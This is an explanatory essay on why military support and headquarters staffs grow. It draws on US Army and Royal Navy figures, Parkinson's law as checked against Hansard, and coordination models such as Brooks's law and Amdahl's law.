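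Equipment has a much clearer effect on divisions of the same period. In 1945 logistics troops made up 14 percent of an American infantry division and 21 percent of an armored one. The light infantry division of the Vietnam War and the armored division in Germany in 1974 had the same basic organization, but the Army had removed much of the light division's heavy equipment. Logistics troops made up 11 percent of the light division and 20 percent of the armored one. Tanks and armored vehicles therefore added seven to nine points to a division's logistics share and three to four points to its headquarters share.

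Newer weapons needed even more support. The M1 tank used three times as much fuel as its predecessor, and the minimum stock of spare parts and repair equipment the Army had to hold rose by 20 percent between 1970 and 1991. McGrath estimates that the logistics part of the force grew by only about 5 percent over roughly the same years. Deliveries can grow faster than the number of people, because a driver with a larger tanker delivers more fuel. The Army also chose to limit its logistics troops in the 1970s, and it could rely on West German firms and later on contractors, whom most counts leave out. The uniformed share therefore probably understates how much extra work the new equipment caused.

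In the armored division of 1986, designed around the M1 tank, the logistics share rose from 20 to 26 percent, which McGrath attributes partly to the upkeep of new tanks and additional helicopters. The headquarters share fell from 35 to 25 percent, so the combat share still rose by four points.

Aircraft add a large tail because mechanics have to work on them between flights. This was already a concern in the First World War. *The Tail to Tooth Ratio*, an article by the historian Roger Miller in the Air Force Journal of Logistics (2004), covers how British and American air services cooperated in training maintenance crews. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) made a similar point about ships. The witness did not want a fixed target for the ratio because a navy that takes on air force capabilities also takes on their supporting elements.

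### Other armies in the same war

If size or equipment drives the tail, armies that fought at the same time but differed in size or equipment should have had different tails. Such comparisons usually use the division slice, or total strength per division. The U.S. Army Military History Institute's *Division Slice & Tooth-to-Tail Ratio* (2006) describes the slice as an average that planners use to estimate supply needs, and it works badly for ranking armies. For the Second World War, the figures differ by a factor of seven.

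| Army | What the count covers | People per division |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Whole army | 93,150 |
| United States | Whole army, with its air forces | 90,200 |
| Britain | Whole army | 84,300 |
| United States | Whole army, without its air forces | 67,900 |
| Australia | Whole army | 64,000 |
| United States | Force in Europe only, June 1945 | 35,500 |
| Australia | Troops abroad only | 31,000 |
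| Germany | Field and replacement armies, June 1941 | about 24,000 |
| Germany | Field army only, June 1941 | about 18,000 |
| Soviet Union | June 1941 | 16,600 |
| Soviet Union | End of the war | 12,300 |

The German rows are rough. They come from dividing the usual estimates for June 1941, about 3.8 million men in the field army and 1.2 million in the replacement army at home, by about 208 divisions.

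The German and Soviet armies had the most divisions and the smallest slices, while Canada, with five divisions overseas, had the largest slice. This is the opposite of what we would expect if size made the tail grow. But it is weak evidence, because the German and Soviet armies also had fewer vehicles per soldier and did much of their fighting within reach of their own railways. McGrath notes that an ordinary American infantry division had about as much motor transport as a German panzergrenadier division, and that Germany raised only 13 of those among more than 200 divisions. The table fits the equipment explanation better, but it can't separate the effect of equipment from that of distance.

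Much of the gap comes from differences in counting. The three American figures describe the same army but differ by a factor of 2.5, depending on whether they include the air forces and the troops at home. Soviet divisions were also much smaller, with perhaps 5,000 men by the end of the war, compared with about 14,300 in an American division in Europe, because the Soviets tended to replace worn-out divisions with fresh ones instead of refilling them as the Americans did. Dividing the division slice by the size of the division gives about 2.5 for both the Americans in Europe and the Soviets at the end of the war.

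The same calculation gives about 2 for the Soviet army in 1941 and 1.3 in 1942, when its divisions had about 10,500 men. Supply needs per soldier can't have changed that much in a few years, so the Soviet ratio mostly followed the number of men per division. On this measure, the difference between the two armies is between nothing and a factor of two. Part of any remaining difference arises because the Soviet Union used more civilians, whom the count leaves out, for labour and to man anti-aircraft guns.

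A larger difference persisted into the Cold War. In 1977 a Soviet mechanised division of 12,500 men had a slice of 17,000, or 1.4 people for each member of the division, while an American one of 16,000 had a slice of 48,000, or 3. The Soviet army was planning for a short war in Europe, close to home, and kept its logistics and medical services small. The American army expected to fight far from home and replace its losses continually. These plans explain much of the gap without any reference to size. Estimates of the American slice also vary. A comparison of NATO and Soviet forces in 1974 put it at 39,000, while McGrath, dividing the whole Army's strength that year by its number of divisions, got 58,000.

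### The survey of 29 countries

Newer comparisons cover whole armed forces. Gansler and Lucyshyn compared the 17 percent of US active-duty personnel in combat specialties in 2011 with an average of 26 percent in other countries. They took that average from a 2010 survey of 29 nations by Gebicke and Magid of the consultancy McKinsey. Accounts of McKinsey's results vary. A press report copied on the StrategyPage forum gives 16 percent for the United States and 54 percent for Norway, with another 11 percent of Norwegian personnel in combat support. A speaker at a US Senate hearing said only that "less than one-quarter" of active troops were in combat roles.

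This is the best evidence for the claim that big forces have big tails, since Norway's armed forces are tiny beside those of the United States. But the two forces also do different jobs. The United States keeps ships, aircraft and bases around the world, while Norway mainly defends its own territory with allies' support. McKinsey grouped countries by military strategy so that each could be compared with others doing a similar job.

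A good part of the nine-point gap could also come from which jobs are done by people in uniform, since the figures leave out civilians and contractors. Gansler and Lucyshyn cite a study by the Defense Business Board, an advisory panel, which found that about a quarter of active US personnel worked in commercial jobs or others that the government did not need its own people to do. If the Pentagon had given all those jobs to contractors, and none were combat jobs, the combat share would have risen from 17 to almost 23 percent, closing about five-eighths of the gap without changing the work being done. Other countries also have soldiers in such jobs, so the true correction is smaller, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it.

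McKinsey also describes a northern European defence ministry that met its goal of moving its tooth-to-tail ratio from 40:60 to 60:40 within three years. It did so mainly by merging duplicate offices for personnel, computing, finance and health services, not by shrinking the force or simplifying its weapons.

### Servants, camp followers and hired drivers

Armies had tails long before they had trucks, but much of the tail was not on their rolls. Frontinus, a Roman writer on stratagems, reports that Philip II of Macedon allowed each cavalryman one attendant and the infantry one servant for every ten men, to carry the hand mills and ropes. Philip set these limits to reduce the number of servants, which suggests that other armies took more. Herodotus gives the Spartans at Plataea in 479 BC seven helots, or state serfs, for each of 5,000 citizen soldiers. If all the helots were servants, only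 one man in eight was a fighter. But Herodotus counts them as light-armed troops, so it was already hard to classify people with two jobs.

In the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), servants, traders, wives and children followed the armies in numbers that could rival the soldiers'. Many were dependants who slowed the army's march. Others cooked, washed, nursed the wounded and looked for food, work that modern armies give to people in uniform or to contractors. A muster roll that listed only the soldiers would show almost no tail.

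Governments later brought some of this labour into the ranks. French gun teams relied on hired civilian drivers until 1800, when Napoleon replaced them with enlisted soldiers. The guns needed as many drivers as before, but the army's recorded tail grew because the drivers now counted as soldiers. Armies also kept using contractors. The Air Force Journal of Logistics traces their support of American forces from the Revolutionary War through every major conflict since. The tail therefore grew over the centuries partly because armies counted more of their supporters. No one can say how much of the growth this explains, because the early figures for followers are mostly guesses.

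### Schools, hospitals and government offices

Sociologists have studied how size affects support staffing in civilian organisations, where they can compare many cases from the same year. They usually measure the administrative share, which is the proportion of staff who manage, keep records or do office work instead of the organisation's main work, such as teaching or nursing.

Terrien and Mills (1955), in *The Effect of Changing Size upon the Internal Structure of Organizations*, found that larger school districts in California had a larger administrative share. Anderson and Warkov (1961), in *Organizational Size and Functional Complexity*, found the opposite in American veterans' hospitals. They proposed that the share falls as more people do the same job in one place, and rises with the number of places and the variety of jobs. That would explain the California result, since a larger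 district usually runs more schools. It would also fit the American division of 2004, which added new kinds of brigades as well as more soldiers.

Blau (1970), in *A Formal Theory of Differentiation in Organizations*, studied state employment agencies. Larger agencies had more specialised departments, which required more administrators, but each supervisor also directed more people. The second effect was larger, so the administrative share fell as agencies grew, though at a decreasing rate.

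To see why the fall should level off, suppose a school district needs five administrators however small it is, and one more for every ten teachers. With 50 teachers, administrators are 17 percent of the staff. With 500 teachers they are 10 percent, and with 5,000 they are 9 percent. Researchers would find a steep decline if they studied only small districts and almost none if they studied only large ones.

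The pattern over time differs from the pattern across organizations of different sizes. Gansler and Lucyshyn report that workers outside production rose from 18.6 percent of the private labour force in 1950 to 31.9 percent in 1987, after which competition pushed firms to cut overhead. This group includes engineers and sales staff as well as administrators. The rise can't be attributed to firms getting bigger, because it took place across the economy while technology and markets changed. Likewise, the growth of American headquarters after 1918 can't be attributed to bigger armies.

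Shrinking organisations complicate the comparison further. *Growth and Decline Processes in Organizations* (Freeman and Hannan, 1975) followed California school districts over several years. Districts added administrators as they added teachers, but did not cut administrators to match when they lost teachers. A small organisation that used to be large may therefore have a higher administrative share than one that was always small.

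The American military has followed the same pattern. Between 1990 and 2010, according to Gansler and Lucyshyn, active-duty personnel fell by more than 30 percent while the number of generals and admirals fell by 10 percent, leaving nearly 30 percent more of them per service member. The force in West Germany had also shrunk by 1974. It had lost people and equipment to the war in Vietnam, and one of its divisions had moved to Kansas in 1968, but the support structure built up since 1945 remained. Some of its 38 percent headquarters share may have been left over from when the force was larger.

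## How headquarters and staffs grew

The headquarters share of a force can rise because each headquarters gets bigger or because there are more of them. Both happened in the US Army. The share also rises when a headquarters takes on people who don't direct anyone, such as radio operators and guards.

### From thirteen people to a thousand

In 1776 an American infantry regiment of 733 had a headquarters of 13 officers and specialists, or 1.8 percent. McGrath finds this proportion remained standard through the nineteenth century. Formations above the regiment existed only in wartime. At the start of the Civil War in 1861, Congress allowed a division commander a staff of four officers and a brigade commander six, although a brigade is the smaller formation. The commander of a corps, which groups several divisions, got seven in 1862. Generals also borrowed people from the regiments under them,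 so they had more help than their allotted staff.

By 1918 a regiment's headquarters had 349 people, partly because it now included a signal platoon that ran communications for the whole regiment. Other headquarters were still small relative to their units. Three people ran an infantry battalion of 1,027, while 25 ran a brigade of 8,072 and 304 ran a division of 28,105.

*Kevlar Legions* (Brown, 2011), an official history of the Army's reorganisation between 1989 and 2005, gives the plan for a new division headquarters of 1,242 people, four times the 1918 number, for a smaller division. But 592 of them were in a battalion that ran the headquarters' communications, supplied it and guarded it, while the 1918 division had its signallers in a separate unit. Without that battalion, the new headquarters had 650 people, about twice as many as in 1918, and made up nearly three times as large a share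 of the division.

| Year | Unit | People in its headquarters | People in the unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776 | Infantry regiment | 13 | 733 | 1.8% |
| 1918 | Infantry regiment | 349 | 3,770 | 9.3% |
| 1918 | Infantry division | 304 | 28,105 | 1.1% |
| 2005 (planned) | Division | 1,242 | about 22,000 | 5.6% |
| 2005 (planned) | Division, without the support battalion | 650 | about 22,000 | 3.0% |

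Most of the 1,242 would not have been directing the battle. The plan put 292 people in two nearly identical mobile command posts, each able to control the fighting without the other. If the planners split them evenly, 146 people were enough to control the fighting. Another 277 worked in a main command post, which followed supply and administration around the clock as well as combat. Another 59 people worked in liaison teams, which kept in touch with other units and with the Navy, Air Force and Marines. A signal company of 212, part of the support battalion, ran the network that connected all of them.

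McGrath compares the armored division of 1943–45 with that of 1974, counting every headquarters down to the battalions. The division grew from 10,670 people to 15,059, and its headquarters troops from 2,265 to 5,279. Headquarters accounted for 69 percent of the additional people, supply and repair for 19 percent, and combat troops for 12 percent.

### More units to direct

Much of this increase came from having more units. The 1974 division had 11 tank and infantry battalions, up from six in its predecessor, and every battalion needs a staff. If headquarters troops had grown only in proportion to these battalions, there would have been about 4,150 of them in 1974, and that growth would account for about five-eighths of the increase. This estimate is rough because the division also had artillery, engineer and supply units with staffs of their own. The other three-eighths came from larger staffs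 or from headquarters for these other kinds of unit.

An army that adds a new kind of weapon or service usually adds a commander for it. By the 1980s a US corps directed ten kinds of large unit besides its divisions, including artillery, helicopters, air defence, chemical defence and military police. It also had finance and personnel groups. The colonels who ran a division's artillery, aviation, engineers and supply also advised the division commander on how to use them. A new kind of unit therefore created work both in its own headquarters and in the one above it.

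In the 1970s the Army's divisions also acquired a materiel management centre, which kept track of supply and repair units inside and outside the division. McGrath gives it as an example of how headquarters multiplied to manage the tail.

Armies also chose to narrow the span of control, the number of subordinates one commander directs. An early nineteenth-century regiment had ten companies, which generally advanced in a line and did not manoeuvre separately. By the Second World War a regiment had about three battalions, each with about three rifle companies. Placing three battalion commanders between a colonel and ten companies raises the number of headquarters above company level from one to four. Brown argues that the extra leaders improved performance as soldiers spread out to survive modern firepower, and that armies have usually become more responsive by narrowing the span of control.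 Some of the growth in headquarters therefore improved fighting performance, though how much is hard to say because weapons and training changed over the same years.

### Better communications

McGrath finds that American headquarters grew as communications improved, "the complete opposite" of the smaller staffs one might expect radios, telephones and computers to allow. Part of the reason is that someone has to operate the equipment, as the signal platoon did in 1918 and the network company did in 2005.

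Better communications may also have increased the amount of information that headquarters ask for. A general who can get a daily report from every company will probably want one, and people then have to write and read those reports. Hooker notes that staffs grew even though the Army bought information technology partly to reduce the number of soldiers it needed. He also cites a US Army War College study, which found that junior officers faced more mandatory requirements than they could complete and that some resorted to "dishonesty and evasion". This fits the idea that easier reporting led to more reporting, but the number of headquarters able to demand reports was also rising, and the study can't separate the two causes.

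Poor communications can also make a small command structure fail. In the 1950s the Army merged the battalion and the brigade into one level of command, the "battle group", to make its divisions less vulnerable to atomic weapons. Among other flaws, this "Pentomic" division depended on communications that did not yet work reliably, and the Army brought brigades back in the early 1960s. By the 1990s satellites and digital networks had removed that obstacle, and some officers again proposed cutting a level of command. The Army did not do so, for reasons that had little to do with communications.

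### Headquarters that nobody needed

Some headquarters served no purpose in battle even when they were new. In 1917 planners wanted a machine-gun company for every infantry battalion, or three per regiment. But Congress had limited the size of a regiment in 1916, and adding three machine-gun companies would have forced each regiment to give up two rifle companies. To stay within the limit, the planners put one company in each regiment, three in a machine-gun battalion under each brigade, and four in another battalion under the division.

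In France the machine-gun companies almost always worked directly for the infantry battalions, as the planners had first intended. McGrath concludes that the machine-gun battalions' headquarters were unnecessary, but the Army kept them. Each division had three, or 90 in the 30 divisions that fought. If each was as small as an infantry battalion's staff, together they had about 270 people in a force of nearly 1.9 million. An army can create useless headquarters and fail to close them, but these used very few people, and they resulted from a legal limit, not from officers trying to enlarge their own staffs.

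The best-known argument that staffs enlarge themselves is in Parkinson (1955), an essay in *The Economist* that uses a navy as an example. Parkinson argued that the number of officials grows at much the same rate whether their work increases, shrinks or disappears. In his account, an overworked official asks for two assistants rather than share the job with an equal, who would be a rival for promotion. The assistants eventually want assistants of their own. Soon seven people are busy passing drafts to one another to produce a letter that one person used to write.

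Parkinson's essay is partly a joke, with a formula for staff growth that "invariably" gives between 5.17 and 6.56 percent a year. But its main evidence is a real case, the Admiralty, which was the headquarters of the Royal Navy. Parkinson wrote that the number of Admiralty officials rose 78 percent, from 2,000 in 1914 to 3,569 in 1928, while the Navy lost about a third of its men and two-thirds of its ships. Management books have since repeated the point, usually without checking the dates.

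In March 1924 a member of Parliament asked why the Admiralty staff had grown from 2,072 to 3,569 since July 1914, according to Hansard (1924), the printed record of Parliament. Later questions and answers in Hansard (1926), Hansard (1927) and Hansard (1930) show that the number then fell.

| Date | Staff at Admiralty headquarters | Increase since July 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| July 1914 | 2,072 | |
| March 1924 | 3,569 | 72% |
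| January 1926 | 3,289 | 59% |
| January 1927 | 3,193 | 54% |
| October 1927 | 3,195 | 54% |
| 1929–30 | 2,932 | 42% |

The last figure comes from a member's question, and the minister did not dispute it. If it is on the same basis as the others, the Admiralty cut its headquarters by 18 percent in about six years. If Parkinson is right, an official staff should never shrink like this in peacetime. Growth from 1914 to 1929–30 averaged a little over 2 percent a year. The essay gives an annual rate of 5.6 percent, but it gets this by dividing the total growth by 14 years. With compounding, its own numbers give 4.2 percent.

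Parkinson rejected the idea that new technology explained the growth, because dockyard officials had increased by only 40 percent and headquarters officials by nearly 80. But according to Hansard, the Admiralty's non-industrial staff (everyone but the manual workers) grew by 53 percent at headquarters and 67 percent elsewhere between August 1914 and October 1927. This count includes people outside the dockyards, so both comparisons could be correct, but the growth was not confined to headquarters.

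The essay then gives 8,118 Admiralty staff for 1935, which would mean the number had almost tripled since 1930. The 1935 figure more likely covers the whole non-industrial staff, which numbered 8,917 in 1927 and so had probably shrunk too.

Ministers gave several reasons for the higher numbers. According to Hansard (1924), new laws on pensions and allowances had made work, about 250 people were still dealing with the aftermath of the war, and the Admiralty had borrowed 65 draughtsmen to design cruisers. These last two groups made up about a fifth of the increase. The Navy had also created a proper planning staff, which had hardly existed before the war. The number of naval officers at headquarters rose from 152 to 253 by 1925 (Hansard, 1925). Ministers added in 1930 that the Admiralty now made torpedoes, cordite and charts that it used to buy from contractors, and that it had been badly understaffed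 in 1914.

In 1930 the minister also argued that the size of the fleet had only a "remote bearing" on the work at headquarters. This is reasonable for weapon design, because designing a submarine takes about as long whether the Navy builds one or twenty. It is less convincing for paying sailors, which should take less work when there are fewer of them. Ministers also had an interest in defending their own department. A committee of Parliament that examined the staff agreed that comparing it with the number of sailors was misleading, according to the minister's answer in Hansard (1928). The committee also found that the Admiralty could make substantial cuts without harming the Navy, according to a news agency report in the Ashburton Guardian, *British Admiralty* (1928).

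Later figures contradict the idea of constant growth even more clearly. The number of civil servants working for the Royal Navy fell from 186,000 in 1954 to 78,000 in 1974, according to Hansard (1974). The number of major ships fell faster, from 321 to 90, so the number of civil servants per ship rose from 579 to 867. The number of naval officers at the Admiralty fell by half between 1946 and 1960, but their share of all naval officers rose from 3.1 to 6.9 percent, by the numbers in Hansard. Their share had been 2.8 percent in 1936.

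Staffs therefore shrink when a force shrinks, but more slowly, as the administrators of the California school districts did. This is a weaker claim than Parkinson's law. Ministers gave an innocent reason for some of the delay. One explained in Hansard (1925) that planning large cuts to the Navy was adding heavy work at headquarters and postponing the cuts there.

### What happened after the cuts

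The US Army reduced its headquarters after Congress ordered it in 1974 to give up support posts in Europe. The armored division designed in 1986 had about 4,300 headquarters troops, nearly 1,000 fewer than in 1974, even though the division had grown by about 2,000 troops. McGrath notes that there may have been more headquarters than before, including new ones for helicopters and engineers, but that they were smaller.

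Divisions of this design won quickly in the Gulf in 1991. This is only limited evidence that the smaller staffs worked well, because Iraq's army was so much weaker that a division with 1,000 more people in its headquarters would presumably have won too. McGrath counted people and did not try to measure how well the staffs worked.

Army planners in the 2000s went further and tried to remove a whole level of command. General Peter Schoomaker, chief of staff from 2003, wanted smaller divisions and corps headquarters and fewer levels between brigade and theatre. The planned division headquarters was small partly because the Army moved many of its support tasks to separate brigades, so the number of people doing that work fell by less than the plan suggests.

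Brown, then the Army's chief historian, describes the problems planners met when they tried to remove a level of headquarters. One version of the plan abolished the numbered armies, such as the Eighth Army in Korea. Word leaked, and commanders telephoned to complain. Some of these headquarters were part of alliances, and without them an American general from another service might end up in charge. Planners then tried abolishing the corps, but war games showed that a single four-star commander could not direct so many divisions. Another proposal put one division commander in charge of others of the same rank, but some doubted that the others would accept it.

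Schoomaker kept the levels of headquarters. Brown writes that the headquarters might be smaller than before, "but there would not necessarily be fewer of them". Worries about span of control were a military reason for this, and the other reasons were politics, careers and alliances.

Hooker reports that the Army staff, which serves the chief of staff, grew by 60 percent after the attacks of September 2001. In the 2010s the Army cut posts from its active division headquarters and set up reserve detachments to fill the gaps when a division deploys. Like the use of contractors, this reduced the number of active soldiers more than it reduced the work.

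In 2025 the Army merged the command that ran its training with the one that planned its future weapons, as part of the restructuring the Pentagon ordered that year. In May 2026 Hooker still described the Army as "awash in staffs". The Army has four corps headquarters, each able to direct up to five divisions, but only ten active divisions. Nine in ten of its generals serve outside combat units. It has one general for every 1,400 enlisted soldiers, up from one for every 6,000 in the Second World War. Some of that increase comes from the Army's smaller size, because each remaining command needs a general however few soldiers there are.

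Hooker does not measure how any of these cuts affected performance, but puts the burden of proof on Army leaders, who Hooker says cannot show that several large headquarters do the job better. One of Hooker's examples is the command created in 2006 to run the Army's bases, which local generals used to oversee. The command was meant to reduce bureaucracy, but it now has 120,000 soldiers and civilians, and in recent years the Army has had a crisis in the condition of its bases. The example is a warning about centralising, but most of those 120,000 people presumably work on running the bases rather than in headquarters, and old buildings and tight budgets can also cause such a crisis.

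### Whether large staffs slow decisions

The main complaint against large headquarters is that they are slow. Jim Storr, a former British officer, argues in a 2022 book that many operational headquarters are no longer fit for purpose. Roberts, reviewing the book in *Land Power Library*, reports that Storr dismisses the supposed extra complexity of modern war and blames slow internal habits that make plans and orders needlessly complicated. In *The Changing Character of Command*, Storr also says that large headquarters are vulnerable to attack and recommends leaving more of the planning to individuals.

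Over many years, Storr asked senior officers in the British Army and allied forces, among other things, whether headquarters take too long to produce their orders. They agreed almost unanimously, according to Royal Signals' *Something Rotten*, an account of a lecture. Their answers carry some weight because they have worked in the headquarters they criticise. But most people will agree that their organisation has too much paperwork, and the answers can't show how much slower a large staff is or whether a smaller one would have made worse decisions.

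The sociologist Anthony King gives the opposing account of why command changed. In *Command*, a study of army divisions based on interviews with generals and observation inside their headquarters, he argues that generals can no longer make most of the important decisions themselves, as they did in the twentieth century. Operations now cover more ground and more kinds of activity, so there are more decisions to make, and commanders share them with deputies and staff. A review on the military site Wavell Room also cites longer planning horizons, and notes that King finds the older style of command even in twentieth-century counter-insurgency campaigns such as those in Kenya and Algiers.

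If King is right, cutting a staff without cutting its tasks would leave decisions unmade or push them down to brigades, which have fewer people to make them. But King only partly addresses Storr's complaint, because a headquarters with more decisions to make can still write orders that are too long. His account explains why more people take part in decisions better than why each decision takes so long.

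Storr reports that every formation in the Australian Army recently "culled" its organisation and procedures. Timed exercises before and after such a cut would test its effects much better than officers' opinions, especially if umpires also judged the quality of the orders. The American division planned in 2005 would have suited such a trial well, because either of its small command posts could have run the same battle as the main one with about half the people.

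## How coordination costs rise with numbers in theory

The US Army's theatre-wide forces had about the same headquarters share as their own divisions. In some mathematical models of coordination, a large group should do as well as a small one because the coordination work per member stays constant. In others, that work grows with the group until it uses up everything the group produces. The difference comes mostly from how many others each member has to deal with.

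### Everyone talks to everyone

If every member of a group of n must keep in touch with every other, each has n − 1 partners. Adding up everyone's partners counts each pair twice, so the group has n(n − 1)/2 links. Three people have three links, four have six, ten have 45 and a million have about 500 billion.

Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, used this formula to help explain why large software projects run late. Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that more than a thousand people worked on at its peak. A project's cost rises with the number of people times the number of months, but its progress rises at the same rate only in jobs like reaping wheat, where workers can split the task and never need to talk. New members also need training, which takes effort in proportion to their number.

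In one of Brooks's examples, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, and the first month's work takes them two months. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. The trainer and the newcomers get nothing else done that month, so with one month left, five people face more than seven person-months of work. The project finishes about as late as it would have without the newcomers. Brooks's law, which he admitted was an oversimplification, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

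The work a group loses to coordination depends on how much time each link takes as well as on the number of links. Suppose each link takes one minute a week from both people, and everyone works 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Each member of a group of n then has a fraction 1 − (n − 1)/2,400 of the week left for the task. The group's output is n times that fraction, which peaks at about 1,200 members, who spend half their time talking and do the work of about 600. A group of 2,401 has no time left for the task, and in a group of a million each member would need nearly 17,000 hours of conversation a week.

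A shared written record saves people from telling each colleague separately, but everyone still has to read it. Each OS/360 programmer had a copy of a workbook containing all the project's documents. Within six months it was five feet thick, and programmers had about 150 changed pages to file each day. Brooks's team switched to microfiche, which cut the workbook's volume to one-eighteenth but left just as much to read. If a million members each added one page a day, everyone would have a million new pages to read daily.

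### A hierarchy with a fixed span

Brooks thought the purpose of organisation was to reduce the communication a project needs. A hierarchy does this by having most members deal only with their manager. If each manager directs s people, n workers need n/s managers, who need n/s² managers above them, and so on up to a single person at the top. For a large group, the total number of managers, n/s + n/s² + …, is very close to n/(s − 1). Workers and managers together number n + n/(s − 1), or ns/(s − 1). Managers are therefore about 1/s of the total, a share that does not depend on n.

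With a span of control of eight people per manager, a million workers need 125,000 direct managers, with further layers of 15,625, 1,954, 245, 31, 4 and 1 above them. That makes 142,860 managers in seven layers, or 12.5 percent of the total headcount. A thousand workers need 144 managers in four layers, or 12.6 percent.

| Span | Managers for a million workers | Layers of managers | Managers' share of everyone |
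|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 333,337 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 142,860 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 52,633 | 5 | 5% |

A span of four gives a headquarters share of 25 percent, close to the US Army's since 1945. The match is partly luck, since the formula assumes one manager for every four people, while an army headquarters may have hundreds of staff for several thousand soldiers. But in an army too, the share stays the same at any size if the span and the staff of each headquarters don't change. In the US Army both changed over the century, and the share rose.

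The hierarchy of a million workers has about 1.1 million links instead of 500 billion, but some messages have to take a long route. For about three quarters of all pairs of workers, the only manager above both is the one at the top. A question sent between them strictly through the chain of command would go up seven links and down seven. A hierarchy therefore works well only when workers who need each other are close together in it. Brooks called the tree structure "a barely passable approximation" to the real pattern of communication, and saw this as the reason organisations add committees and task forces.

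The 1/s share leaves out the time these extra channels take and the coordination that workers do themselves. *What makes Individual I's a Collective We; Coordination mechanisms & costs* (Yoon, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which university faculty spent about 45 percent of their working week on meetings, email, scheduling and administration. If workers under a span of eight spent the same share of their time on coordination, it would take 52 percent of the whole group's time instead of 12.5 percent.

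### What gets lost between layers

Managers also lose some of the message as they pass it on. The economist Oliver Williamson proposed a model of this in 1967, and *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) restates and extends it. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies. If that fraction is *a* at every step, and the fractions multiply, then *a*^*k* of the leader's intentions survive *k* steps.

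If each of seven layers of managers passes on 95 percent of what the leader wants (a = 95 percent), about 70 percent reaches the workers. With four subordinates per manager, there would be ten layers, and 60 percent would reach the workers. With 20 subordinates per manager, there would be five layers, and 77 percent would. But a manager with 20 subordinates has less time for each of them, so a may fall. If it falls to 90 percent, only 59 percent gets through the five layers, less than through seven layers at 95 percent.

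Williamson based the idea on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one experiment, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

The loss slows the growth of useful work but does not reverse it. With a span of eight, each extra layer allows eight times as many workers, who do 8 × 0.95 or 7.6 times as much useful work. A firm would stop growing only because its wage bill rises eightfold with each layer. Suppose each worker's output, if nothing got lost, were worth 1.5 times the cost of that worker and a share of the managers. A firm with seven layers and 2.1 million workers would then earn about 5 percent more than it spends, while a firm with eight layers would lose money.

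Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn report the economists Marris and Mueller's argument that monitoring can stop errors from accumulating as a message is passed along, and reply that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. Their reply holds for people who know only what the previous person told them, but a subordinate can often read the original order, and a manager can inspect the work and send it back. These checks preserve more of the message, but they take time, so an organisation that uses them spends more time on coordination.

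Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a manager with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions and gets worse answers. Control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs, and it collapsed in the other two when they ran for longer. But control did not collapse in an earlier version, in which answers worsened only in proportion to the questions. They considered this unrealistic and raised the quality of the request to the power 1.2. The collapse therefore depends on an assumption that they support only indirectly, with experiments on memory.

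### Managers who take only the hard problems

In the hierarchies above, each manager has a fixed number of subordinates. The economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model explains where that number comes from. In the model, each worker meets one problem per unit of time, solves it if it is familiar, and otherwise passes it to a manager. Managers learn the rarer problems, so nobody has to learn everything. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys the research that followed.

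Let q be the fraction of problems that workers can't solve, and h the time a manager needs to deal with one of them. A manager with m workers receives mq questions and spends hmq units of time on them. The manager is fully occupied when hmq = 1, so the span, or number of workers per manager, is 1/(hq). If workers pass on 20 percent of their problems and each problem takes a manager half a unit of time, a manager can handle ten workers.

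Managers pass problems they can't solve to the next layer. If a million workers need 100,000 managers in the first layer, and every layer solves 80 percent of what it receives, the second layer needs 20,000 managers and the third 4,000. All the layers together need about 125,000, or 11 percent of all workers and managers. As with a fixed span, the share is the same for a thousand workers as for a million.

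Easier communication lowers h. If h halved to a quarter of a unit, the million workers would need about 62,500 managers, or 6 percent of the organisation. But training costs money, so when workers can get help more easily, the organisation may save by training them less. If workers then passed on 40 percent of their problems instead of 20, the first layer would again need 100,000 managers. This may be one reason American headquarters did not shrink as radios and computers improved, though there were other causes too.

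Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite some support for the model, including a study of American law firms in which more knowledgeable managers led larger teams. That supports the account of how managers and workers divide up knowledge, but it does not test the total share of managers. The model understates the difficulty of coordination in some ways, since it assumes that workers lose no time waiting for an answer and managers never misunderstand the question. It also overstates the difficulty by assuming that workers don't know who has the answer, so problems climb the hierarchy one layer at a time. Workers who could find the right specialist directly could skip the layers in between.

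### Work that cannot be split

Even in a group that coordinates perfectly, some steps must wait for others. If a job takes one person 100 hours and five of those hours must happen in sequence, more people can help only with the other 95, so n members take 5 + 95/n hours. In general, if σ is the fraction of the work that must happen in sequence, n members work 1/(σ + (1 − σ)/n) times as fast as one, and the speedup can never exceed 1/σ.

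If 5 percent of a job can't be divided among members (σ = 0.05), a group can finish it at most 20 times as fast as one member could. Nineteen members reach half that limit, finishing a 100-hour job in ten hours. A million members would finish the divisible part in a third of a second, but almost all of them would then wait five hours for the rest.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, although Amdahl (1967) did not write down the equation (*Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, 2020). The computers Amdahl considered spent 40 percent of their instructions on managing data, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Amdahl thought that designers of special machines might halve this share but would probably never cut it to a third, so data management alone would limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*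 (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared the law with the speed of small teams of AI agents and found that it set a clear upper bound.

Amdahl's law measures elapsed time on a job of fixed size. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) compares it with Gustafson's law, which assumes that the shareable work grows with the number of members while the sequential work stays the same. If there are 95 hours of shareable work for every member and five hours of sequential work in total, a million members do 950,000 times as much as one in the same time. This assumption often suits large groups better, because a million people usually take on a bigger job than ten would. But a bigger job usually needs more planning too, and Gunther notes that truly linear growth has proved hard to achieve in practice.

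### When extra members reduce output

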